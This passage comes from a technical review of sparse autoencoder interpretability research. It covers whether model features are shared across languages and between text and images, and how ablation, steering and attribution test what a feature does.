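To find out what the language-specific features do, the researchers added or subtracted all of one language's features together, in every layer. Subtracting them raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, mainly in that language. Adding them had little effect on that language but could badly disrupt the others. The researchers also had the model write from an empty prompt 100 times at each setting. When they added the features more strongly, the model wrote in the target language more often but also produced more incoherent text. When it wrote code, the comments and strings could switch to the new language while the syntax stayed in English.

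For contrast, Andrylie and colleagues subtracted the features common to all 15 languages. They describe the effect as even, but at the strongest setting the rise in perplexity ranged from about 10% in English and French to 26% in Turkish and Bulgarian. Features that fire in every language can therefore have a larger effect in some languages than in others.

The descriptions of individual features may be unreliable. One Korean-specific feature is described as recognising King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but it passed the thresholds, so it must fire on more than 10% of Korean tokens. Its description comes from its strongest examples and probably covers a small part of what activates it. Firing rates also don't measure how strongly a feature fires. One feature that counts as Japanese-specific fires strongly on pieces of Bulgarian words.

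### Opposites in English, French and Chinese

Overlap in the features active across whole paragraphs doesn't show whether the model uses the shared features to produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied this in a single task, asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a map of how strongly the active features influence one another and the output.

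The three graphs had much the same structure. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while a separate group tracked the language of the prompt, for instance by firing on an opening quotation mark in French. Both paths led to features for the correct word in that language. Of the 27 features the team classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential features.

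They then replaced each part of the computation in turn:

- Operation. They suppressed the features for opposites and put in features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- Operand. They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
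- Language. They replaced the early features that track the prompt's language with those of another language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two swaps are more impressive because features from an English prompt produced French and Chinese answers. If those features had stood for English words, the model should have switched to English or failed. However, the team had to amplify the synonym features to about four times their natural strength to change the answer, and they used six times. The researchers also selected successful examples, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

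Grammatical concepts give similar results, and they make a good test because languages mark them so differently. A plural feature that fires on an English "-s" and on quite different endings in other languages can't be responding to spelling. Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on two models of 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and the more multilingual Aya. According to Andrylie and colleagues' summary, they found that features shared across languages often capture abstract grammatical concepts. Brinkmann and colleagues also intervened on such features to check that they affect what the models write. They concluded that a model's internal common language may consist of concepts rather than English words.

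### Firing together and being interchangeable

A feature can be active in two languages but affect the model differently in each. It might be strongly active on an English sentence and weakly active on its Spanish translation, and later layers might depend on that difference. Counting the features that are active in both languages would miss this, because the count records only whether each feature is active. A stricter test runs the model on text in one language but replaces the feature's value with its value from the other language. If the model's output hardly changes, the two values are interchangeable.

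Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for five models and six languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The procedure was as follows:

1. Have the model solve 250 school maths problems in each language, and keep only those it gets right in all six.
2. Replay two solutions to the same problem in different languages. Take an activation vector from each, at the same layer and the same distance from the end of the reasoning.
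3. Convert both vectors into feature activations with an SAE that keeps the 128 strongest features.
4. For every feature active in both, replace its value in one language with its value in the other. Leave the remaining features and the SAE's reconstruction error as they were.
5. Let the model continue, and compare its next-token probabilities at the end of the reasoning with those of the original run.

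The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) the probability after the swap, the divergence is

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero if nothing changes. With two possible tokens, a shift from 80/20 to 70/30 gives 0.03, and a reversal to 20/80 gives 0.83. Bogdanov and Huang divide the divergence by the number of swapped features, because swapping 100 values will disturb a model more than swapping five. The ranges below are for ordinary SAEs across all the layers they tested.

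| Model | Active features in common | KL per swapped feature | Most likely next token changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.009–0.026 | 18–63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 0.008–0.046 | 17–36% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 0.005–0.017 | 13–38% |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 0.003–0.011 | 5–13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.004–0.018 | 9–18% |

The differences in sharing are enormous for models of similar size. In the two Qwen models, sharing rises with depth, and in the smaller one the divergence per feature falls at the same time, from 0.042 at layer 16 to 0.0085 at layer 26. There the two kinds of evidence agree. In Gemma they don't. Its languages have nearly all their active features in common, yet each swapped feature does about as much damage as in Llama, whose languages have hardly any in common. (The last column is no guide here, because a swap in Gemma changes well over 100 features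 and one in Llama only about seven.)

A control experiment helps to explain Gemma's result. Bogdanov and Huang repeated some swaps with values from a different maths problem. In six of the seven layers they checked with a Qwen or Llama model or with Phi or Gemma,

 the change of problem moved the divergence by more than 10%, usually upwards. The exception was Gemma's layer, where it went from 0.0088 to 0.0081. Gemma has about 90% of its active features in common whatever the problem, so most of that overlap would vanish against a baseline of unrelated texts.

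Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of SAEs with an extra loss term that rewards similar feature activations for the same problem in different languages. By geometric measures, the languages were more alike at nearly every layer. But the divergence per swapped feature fell at all 25 Qwen layers and rose at all 16 Gemma layers, with mixed results for Llama and Phi. Training SAEs for overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that their features are interchangeable.

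The study provides less evidence about reasoning than its title implies. Among the most consistently common features, the researchers found ones that fire on the full stop before the final answer, on the verb that introduces it ("is", "ist", "es"), and on words that open a reasoning step. These features track the layout of a solution more than its mathematics. The test also excludes every problem that a model failed in any language, which left only about 60 problems for Llama and Phi. When the researchers scaled the activations differently, the result of comparing the two kinds of SAE held for the Qwen layers but reversed at several Llama and Phi layers.

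### When a model settles on a language

Overlap changes with depth, so it helps to know what happens at each layer. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated the choice of language from the choice of content by copying whole activation vectors between translation runs. They picked sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi into English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri into English. They then copied the vector at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

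As a control, they copied vectors from good runs on other sentences. If a vector from any sentence works, it must carry something general, such as the output language, but if only the matching sentence's vector works, it carries that sentence's content.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying had little effect before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16, copying vectors from runs with English output began to switch the output to English, and the source sentence made no measurable difference. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On a four-choice reading test, copying the matching vector gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with vectors from other questions stayed near chance. The choice between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, was made only around layer 24. The evidence for this is weaker, because copying switched at most 12% of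 outputs between such pairs.

The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the changes were gradual, so its first two stages are harder to tell apart. The experiment altered only the last token, so it shows only when information becomes usable at that token. The model may have computed the content earlier at other tokens.

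SAE features did not reproduce the switch to English. Whole vectors put 76–97% of Gemma's outputs into English, but adding or removing the three to seven features that Qian and Scherrer had matched to the languages left the share at 0–5%, the same as with no intervention. Poor reconstruction is probably not the cause, because Gemma's SAEs rebuilt these vectors with an error of only 4–10% of their length. Andrylie and colleagues did change the output language with features, but they altered all of a language's features in every layer, whereas Qian and Scherrer altered a few at one token in one layer. The signal may be spread over more features than the small sets contained.

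### What can distort the overlap

Translations keep names, numbers and often punctuation unchanged, so features that fire on these can raise the overlap between languages. The baseline of unrelated texts doesn't correct for this, because an unrelated paragraph contains different names and numbers. Suppose two of the six common features in the glacier example fire on "Mont Blanc" and "4,800". Without them, the overlap falls from 6/14 (0.43) to 4/12 (0.33). A stricter test would use passages without names or figures, or add a baseline of texts that mention the same names in another context. Maths problems are especially prone to this effect, and Bogdanov and Huang attribute some of their common features to the fact that the final answer is always a number.

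The overlap might also come from English-heavy training data, because a model that learned mostly from English might represent other languages in terms of English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on five languages, with the share of English ranging from 20% to 90%, and one more on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. For every feature they computed an entropy across languages, much as in SAE-LAPE. In all the 12-layer models, including the one without English, the average entropy rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The pattern was absent in models with only four layers.

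So shared features in the middle layers don't require English. However, the measure is weaker evidence that features respond to the same meaning across languages, because it doesn't compare translations. A feature that fires on commas in every language gets a perfect score, and the average gives more weight to features that fire often. The researchers partly addressed this by drawing attribution graphs for individual sentences, and again found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers.

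The dictionary's own training data can also affect the measured overlap between languages. Google's Gemma Scope SAEs were trained mainly on English text, and those that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama mostly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. If such a dictionary has no feature for a concept in Thai, the model may still represent it. The SAE might leave the concept in its reconstruction error, which would lower the overlap, or rebuild it from features learned from European languages, which could raise it. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by training their transcoders on equal samples of all five languages in their study. Even so, their tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, so features shared across languages could fire only after the model's first few layers had reassembled the words.

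The choice of layer alone can determine the result, because a dictionary from the middle of a model will look much more multilingual than one from the last few layers. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a middle layer, which probably helped it respond in so many languages.

### Neutral or close to English

Features that work in many languages could still be closer to English than to other languages. Some of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an intermediate layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Wendler and colleagues asked a model to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, no suitable word appeared in the first half of the layers, and then the English "flower" suddenly became likely. Schut and colleagues also found that models favour English.

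The logit lens shows a layer's contents only as words. If a model has a language-neutral concept of a flower that is most strongly connected to the English word, the lens will show "flower" even though the model hasn't translated anything into English. Lindsey and colleagues found such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its multilingual features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages, which relied more on additional features specific to a word in one language. They describe the multilingual features as truly multilingual, with English as the default output.

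Qian and Scherrer's layer map is compatible with this. At the switching layer in Gemma, a vector from the matching sentence worked no better than one from another sentence. It should have worked better if the switch to English came from translating the sentence. The switch therefore appears to reflect a general tendency towards English that does not depend on the sentence's content.

Training data still affects how strongly models favour English. When Harrasse and colleagues raised the share of English, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%. Together, the results suggest that models form a common set of concepts without English, and that their bias towards English grows with the amount of English in the data.

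### When a feature should be language-specific

Some features should respond to only one language. A model has to represent which language it is reading and which one to write, and it needs separate features to turn the concept of largeness into "grand" or "large". Andrylie and colleagues counted which language's features fired on a text, and this alone identified the language almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. The method needs features that fire on one language and not on others.

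Grammar requires both shared and language-specific features. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether models use the same internal mechanisms where English and Chinese build words and sentences alike, and different ones where they don't. Chinese has no past-tense verb endings, so a feature for those endings has nothing to respond to in Chinese, but a feature for the idea that something happened in the past should fire in both languages. Harrasse and colleagues found that the features for articles and similar small words stayed largely language-specific, as one would expect when German has "der", "die" and "das" and English has only "the".

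Whether a lack of overlap between languages is a fault therefore depends on how the feature is described. "French past-tense endings" is a good description of a feature that fires only on French, and the researcher can check its specificity and sensitivity within French. But "security vulnerabilities" is too broad a description if the feature fires only on English discussions of them. A detector built on that feature would miss every warning in Hindi, and an English-only test set would not show this.

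## Whether a feature carries over from text to images

Unlike a translation, a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge need not contain any text, so a feature that fires on both the photograph and the bridge's name is very unlikely to be responding to spelling or grammar. Researchers look for such features in two kinds of model and get very different results.

Claude 3 Sonnet is a language model that also accepts images. In such models, an image encoder typically turns patches of the image into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the vectors for text tokens. A feature can therefore activate on a text token or on an image patch.

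CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, is a joint embedding model. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its whole input into a single vector. Training moves an image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. CLIP outputs these vectors rather than text, and people use them to find pictures that fit a description or to classify a picture by comparing it with descriptions of the possible classes. Researchers usually train SAEs for such models on the final vectors, so a feature fires on a whole image or caption.

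### From a Spider-Man neuron to Claude 3 Sonnet

The idea of a unit that responds to a concept in any form comes from neuroscience. Researchers using electrodes in people's brains found a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported a similar neuron in CLIP, which responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him, to spiders and to the word "spider". By contrast, a face neuron in the older vision model Inception v1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

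However, the CLIP neuron is in the image encoder, which received the word "spider" as a picture of text. The neuron therefore shows that CLIP can link a picture of a thing with a picture of its name, but not that the image and text encoders represent the concept in the same way.

The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet is stronger on this point, because the model received real text as well as real images. Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge feature fired on relevant images, and so did their features for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Since they had trained the SAE on text alone, the link between words and pictures must have been in the model already.

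But the researchers picked all four features by hand. They write that "many" features respond to both text and images but give no rate for the whole dictionary. Estimating one would require a random sample of features and a set of images chosen without those features in mind, including images that should not activate each feature.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, counted multimodal features in another language model that takes images, LLaVA-NeXT 8B. They examined the first 5,000 features of a dictionary of about 131,000. For each feature, they collected the five images and the five texts with the highest average activation, and had a larger model describe what each set had in common. They called a feature multimodal if both CLIP and a comparable model, ALIGN, scored the similarity of its two descriptions above 0.8.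 They found 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, so about 5% of the features with a usable description were multimodal.

That percentage depends heavily on the threshold. Of 249 features with descriptions for both images and text, 223 count as multimodal at a threshold of 0.7, but only 23 at 0.9. The descriptions may also be more alike than the activations justify, because the larger model was given the accompanying question and answer when it described the images, and the accompanying pictures when it described the texts.

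### Pictures written as text

A language model can also process pictures written as text. ASCII art builds them from keyboard characters, and SVG code describes a drawing as a list of circles, lines and other shapes. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for features that fire both on such drawings and on ordinary prose. They used several of Anthropic's models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and removed every comment or label that could have revealed what a drawing showed.

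One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the eyes of an ASCII face and on the circles that form the eyes of an SVG face. Whether it fires depends on context. An "@" activates it when placed below the outline of a head, but not by itself. In SVG, a circle for the face has to come before the eyes. Moving the eyes above the rest of the drawing stopped the feature from firing.

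This dependence on order limits sensitivity, because a language model reads the code from top to bottom and can't use a face it hasn't reached yet. In the code for one dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature fired. When the researchers moved the nose after the eyes, one did. Specificity was also limited. After the researchers moved the curved lines of another dog's mouth and tail away from its eyes, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar.

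Tarng and colleagues then tested whether such features also affect what the model draws. They gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before it learns to act as an assistant) the code of a smiling face and asked for a similar picture. Without steering, it produced nearly the same face. They chose the features to steer by looking for ones that fired on plain sentences about a concept. The results included the following:

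- Steering negatively on a "say smile" feature turned the smile into a frown. At about half that strength, the mouth was straight.
- The same feature also produced a frown in an ASCII face.
- Steering positively on a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.
- A "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles.

Features with "say" in their names promote particular words in the output. They worked better for steering than features that respond to a concept in the input. A feature that responds to smiles in a drawing may therefore be the wrong one for changing the smile.

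These results go further than the results with photographs in one respect, because features found in prose changed the geometry of a drawing. But both the prose and the drawings reached the model as text tokens, so the experiment doesn't test the connection to an image encoder. Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and Tarng and colleagues report examples rather than success rates.

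### A score for sharing

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, use a simple modality score. Given a set of images and their captions, it is the share of a feature's average activation that falls on the images:

$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}[f_i]}$$

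A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on captions scores 0, and one that activates equally on both scores 0.5.

Suppose a feature for dogs fires on 100 of 1,000 photographs, always with strength 3, and on 50 of the 1,000 captions, always with strength 2. Its average activation is 0.3 on the images and 0.1 on the captions, so the score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. A sound feature can still fire less on captions, because a caption such as "a woman on a bench" may leave out the dog beside her.

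In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) average the squared activations instead, which gives more weight to strong ones. The dog feature then averages 0.9 on the images and 0.2 on the captions, so it scores 0.82. They count a feature as shared if its score lies between 0.05 and 0.95. This range is generous, because a feature can have 19 times as much squared activation on images as on captions and still count as shared. They report that their results hardly depend on the cut-off, since most scores are close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

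A feature can score 0.5 without having one meaning. For example, a feature that fires equally strongly on 100 photographs of dogs and 100 captions about cooking would score 0.5. To rule this out, researchers have to check that the feature fires on both the image and the caption from the same pair.

### Separate features for images and text

In joint embedding models, most features do not carry over from text to images. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and three other models that relate images to text, using 600,000 vectors from a collection of captioned photographs. In all four models, almost every feature fired nearly exclusively on images or nearly exclusively on text. Changing the proportion of images in the SAE's training data changed the number of image and text features, but the most active features stayed much the same. An imbalance between images and captions in that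 data therefore can't be the whole explanation for the split.

Part of the explanation is that CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of its vector space, a separation called the modality gap. CLIP still works because it only has to rank candidates. If every caption vector contains the same extra component, orthogonal to every image vector, that component adds nothing to the dot products and leaves the ranking unchanged.

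A feature that fires on only one medium may still represent more than that medium. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many feature directions were almost perpendicular to the directions that separate images from text. An image feature and a text feature could therefore point in similar directions and fire on matching image-text pairs. To find such features, the researchers devised a bridge score, which multiplies how strongly two features fire together on matching pairs by the cosine of the angle between their directions.

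Image and text features that respond to the same concept can point in different directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors, then looked for pairs of features whose activations were correlated across matching images and captions. In CLIP, one pair responded to baseball, with a correlation of 0.67. The cosine distance between its two directions (1 minus the cosine of the angle) was 0.42, which is an angle of about 55°. For a pair that responded to policemen, the distance was 0.50, an angle of 60°. The researchers found the same tendency in four joint embedding models. More strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer in direction, but even for pairs with correlations of at least 0.8, the distances did not cluster near zero.

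Some of this distance could be noise from training two SAEs. Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained an SAE for one model with different random seeds and compared the best-matching directions. The average similarity was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, but only 0.16 for all 4,096. Retraining therefore produces a distance of about 0.08 for a common feature, far less than 0.42, but for a rare feature it could by itself produce a larger distance than those for baseball and policemen. The comparison is rough because the SAEs and data differ, but it suggests that the result is most reliable for common concepts.

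If the directions do differ, the SAE can reconstruct the concept better with two features than with one. Each feature has only one direction, so a shared feature would have to point halfway between the two. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, the shared feature loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared strength in each medium, which is 21% for baseball and 25% for policemen, while two separate features lose nothing. An SAE trained only for reconstruction and sparsity will therefore tend to split the concept, even though people would regard it as one.

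The image direction for baseball could also be the sum of a shared part and an image-specific part, and the text direction the sum of the same shared part and a text-specific part. If the shared part accounts for 58% of the squared length, the angle between the two directions is the same as before. Dhimoïla and colleagues built their synthetic data on this ambiguity, using two dictionaries. One has shared features with small additions for each medium, and the other has separate image and text features. Both produce exactly the same vectors, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

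### Training for shared features

Dhimoïla and colleagues prefer the description with shared features and change the training to find it. They add a penalty that favours similar feature activations for an image and its caption. If z_I and z_T are the lists of activations for a matching pair, each scaled to length 1, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[z_I \cdot z_T]$$

where β is the weight of the penalty. They trained ordinary and aligned SAEs on six joint embedding models. The reconstructions were almost equally good. In CLIP, the explained variance fell from 86% to 84%. But many more of the links between matching images and captions now involved shared features. The remaining one-medium features captured things such as badly cropped photographs and lists of names.

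Training may itself create the sharing that the study measures. The penalty encourages features to fire together on matching pairs, and one of the study's main measures of success is how much shared features do this. An improvement on that measure is therefore almost guaranteed. When β was above about 0.001, some features began to fire on every input, which made them perfectly shared between images and text but meaningless.

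Dhimoïla and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence in reply. On synthetic data where the image and text directions for each concept really differed, the aligned SAE recovered the true features about as well as the ordinary one, so the penalty had not created false shared features. Where the directions were practically identical, the ordinary SAE's activations had an average similarity of 0.29 to the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. They also removed all the one-medium features and tested whether the reconstructed vectors could still be used to match images with captions. Recall fell by about two percentage points or less in five models, but by 12.5 points in the smaller CLIP model. That larger drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that the removal does no harm.

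Lee and colleagues are more sceptical of the penalty. In their simplified case with a single concept, merging the two directions adds 1 − ρ to the reconstruction error and brings a reward of λ(1 + ρ)/2, where λ is the weight of the alignment term. Merging therefore lowers the total loss once λ exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), whether or not the directions belong together. They also tested synthetic data with a distance of 0.5 between matching directions, about the level they had seen in real models. A stronger penalty of this type improved alignment but made the recovered features less accurate.

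Their alternative is to keep the two separate SAEs and match their features afterwards by correlation, which leaves every direction unchanged. On real CLIP vectors, the matched features ranked the right caption first for 16% of images, compared with 6% for a single ordinary SAE and 5% for one with the penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues. But the matching procedure gives every working image feature a partner, however poor the fit, so a match is evidence of a shared concept only when the correlation is strong. The evidence is better if the correlation also holds on image-caption pairs that weren't used for matching.

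In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) observed that the features of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a language model that takes images, are messier on images than on text. A feature for a park bench might also fire on the grass around it. Their method divides each picture into regions by grouping patches that are close together and linked by the model's attention. Extra terms in the loss encourage each feature to cover a whole region and different regions to use different features. The method does not reward agreement between images and text.

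At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the corresponding object rose from 0.52 to 0.59. At layer 5, the proportion of features with matching descriptions for images and text rose by 4.3%. This gain is small, and measuring it relied on language models to write and compare the descriptions. But it is less likely to be a product of the training target, because no term in the loss compared an image with its text.

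### What a causal test requires

Better matching scores can't settle whether a model uses a feature in the same way for text and images. Training SAEs to increase the overlap between languages did not reliably make their features interchangeable, and the same could happen here. A convincing test on a language model that takes images would have several parts:

1. Choose the feature and write its description from text alone, so that every picture is a new case.
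2. Show the model a photograph of a dog on a beach, ablate its dog feature and ask what is in the picture. The answer should lose the dog and keep the beach. Ablating the feature on a written description of the scene should have the same effect.
3. Replace the feature's value on the photograph with its value on the description, as Bogdanov and Huang did between languages, and use a value from an unrelated description as the control.
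4. Repeat the interventions with other features of similar strength, to check that any disturbance of that size wouldn't do the same.

In a simpler intervention, Lanza and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT for a story about a person, with and without an image, and forced one textual, one visual and one multimodal feature to nearly 20 times the average activation. The story seemed to change more with the image present, and more for the multimodal feature than for the other two. This is only an illustration, because they tested one feature of each kind on a single prompt.

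Joint embedding models produce no text, so the test has to use retrieval. Lee and colleagues picked the text feature most closely associated with each of 80 kinds of object, took the direction of its matched image feature, and added it to the vectors of photographs that didn't contain the object. They then looked up the nearest photographs in the collection. Their matched features retrieved pictures of the object more reliably than features from the SAEs with alignment penalties. So a feature identified from captions can be used to find a direction that changes an image vector in the expected way. The test can't show whether a language model would use that direction when answering a question.

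### Concrete cases and abstract discussion

Most of these experiments concern visible objects. Tarng and colleagues leave open whether drawings also activate features for more abstract things, such as an artistic style. Within text, Templeton and colleagues report an abstract feature for security vulnerabilities that fires both on code that contains one and on general discussion of the subject, although the two share little vocabulary.

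Testing this properly takes four kinds of text:

| | Security vulnerability | No vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A login program that an attacker could bypass | The same program with the flaw fixed |
| Prose | An article on how attackers exploit such flaws | An article on making programs run faster |

The feature should fire on both texts in the left column and on neither in the right. If it also fires on the repaired program, it may only be responding to code that deals with passwords.

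Templeton and colleagues used near misses of this sort to test a different feature, which responds to errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on an attempt to divide by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions. This showed that the feature was not a general detector of typing mistakes, a possibility the first examples alone had left open.

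When a feature fires on both concrete examples of a concept and abstract discussion of it, that is good evidence that the feature represents the concept, but it can also make the feature less reliable for monitoring. A monitor for insecure code would also go off when the model explained a vulnerability to a student. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about their deception features, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

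## Whether changing a feature changes the model's output

Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature may respond consistently to a concept but have no function in the model. To test whether it has one, researchers change the feature while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

### How the intervention works

To force feature i to a strength t, researchers change only that feature's term in the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector x. They leave the other features and the reconstruction error as they were. The feature currently contributes f_i(x) times its direction d_i, so the new vector is

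$$x' = x + \big(t - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

The later layers then run on x′ instead of x. Setting t = 0 ablates the feature by subtracting its contribution, and using any other value of t is called steering. The reconstruction error does not appear in the formula because it is the same before and after the change, so a poor reconstruction does not by itself disturb the model.

Suppose x = (3, 1), and a feature with direction (1, 0) is active at strength 2. Ablating the feature gives (1, 1), and clamping it to 10 gives (11, 1). After the ablation, the vector still has a component of 1 in the feature's direction, because ablation subtracts only the activation that the SAE computed for the feature. If shrinkage has made that activation too small, some of the concept remains.

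Templeton and colleagues express t in multiples of the highest activation they observed. They also use negative values, which subtract the feature's direction, even though the feature's activation is never negative.

Some experiments feed the model the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector. A feature's effect should then be measured against the run with the full reconstruction, because the reconstruction itself changes the output. Suppose a token's logit, the score from which the model computes its probability, is 8.0 normally, 7.1 with the reconstruction, and 7.0 with the reconstruction minus one feature. The feature's effect is 0.1, but comparing the last run with the first would give 1.0. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use the reconstruction as the baseline when they measure the effects of single features.

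Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature on a given input, and steering tests whether the feature is enough to produce a behaviour. A feature can pass either test and fail the other.

### Estimating effects with attribution

Ablation is slow because it requires a separate run of the model for each active feature at each token. With nearly 300 active features per token, a prompt of 20 tokens could take almost 6,000 runs. Attribution estimates the effects of all these features from a single gradient calculation.

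Let M be the logit of the token of interest minus the logit of a comparison token, for instance "sad" minus "happy". The gradient of M with respect to x gives the rate at which M changes as the activation vector moves in each direction. The attribution of feature i is

$$a_i = f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x M\big)$$

A feature's attribution approximates how far M would fall if the feature went to zero. A feature with strength 8 whose direction changes M by 0.05 per unit has an attribution of 0.4. Another with strength 2 and a rate of 0.6 per unit has an attribution of 1.2, so its estimated effect on M is three times as large even though it is a quarter as active.

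The approximation assumes that M changes at a constant rate as the feature is reduced to zero. If a later part of the model is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input no longer affect it, the gradient is close to zero even though removing the whole feature might have a large effect.

In two case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature. The ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.8 with the attribution estimates, but only 0.12 with activation strength. Attribution therefore looks like a good way to shortlist features for ablation, although two prompts are little evidence for a general rule.

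### Active features and influential features

One of the two prompts was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The model has to infer John's mood, and the researchers measured how much each feature favoured "sad" over "happy". The same two features ranked highest by attribution and by ablation. One fires when someone wants to be alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other fires on expressions of sadness and was active on "John feels". By the middle layer the model had already begun to infer that John was sad, but later layers still used his wish to be alone.

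Ranking the features by average activation is less informative. Several of the strongest fire on the marker that opens every text. Excluding those leaves the feature for wanting to be alone first again, but the next two fire on "be" in phrases like "want to be" and on the word "alone". These two track the prompt's wording and don't explain why the model output "sad".

The gap was wider on the second prompt, which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The comparison was between "Sacramento" and "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These correspond to the steps a person would take to reach the answer. A list of the most active features would hardly have revealed them, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and California 97th. Only three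 of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

These features might have influenced the output only because the prompt was about a Californian athlete. To check, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which should be Boston. The features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the most influence, followed by ones for rivalry and competition, but those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect. A feature's influence therefore depended on the question as well as the topic.

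Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison tokens, attribution and ablation sometimes picked out features for trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, the influential features related only to the words of the prompt or the output. They suspect that the interesting computation on those prompts happened before or after the one layer they studied.

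### The code error feature

Templeton and colleagues ran the full sequence of tests on their code error feature, from what makes it fire to how changing it affects the model's output. They had already ruled out that it detects typing mistakes in general, because it fired on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English.

The feature also fired on invalid input to a function. The texts that activated it most included array overflows, false assertions such as 1 = 2, and programs that exited with an error code. "Errors in code" therefore describes the feature better than "misspelled variables". The researchers suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error, so this one may not fire on every kind.

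All of this concerns what the feature responds to. To test its effect on the output, they gave the model a transcript of a Python session that defined a function for adding two numbers and then called it with 1 and 2. In some versions, the function misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt":

| Function in the prompt | Code error feature | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Clamped to 3 times its maximum | An error message |
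| Contains "rihgt" | Unchanged | An error message about the unknown name "rihgt" |
| Contains "rihgt" | Clamped to −5 times its maximum | 3, as if there were no bug |
| Contains "rihgt", followed by a prompt for new code | Clamped to −5 times its maximum | The function again, with the bug fixed |

The error in the first row is pure invention. According to the message, Python cannot add two integers.

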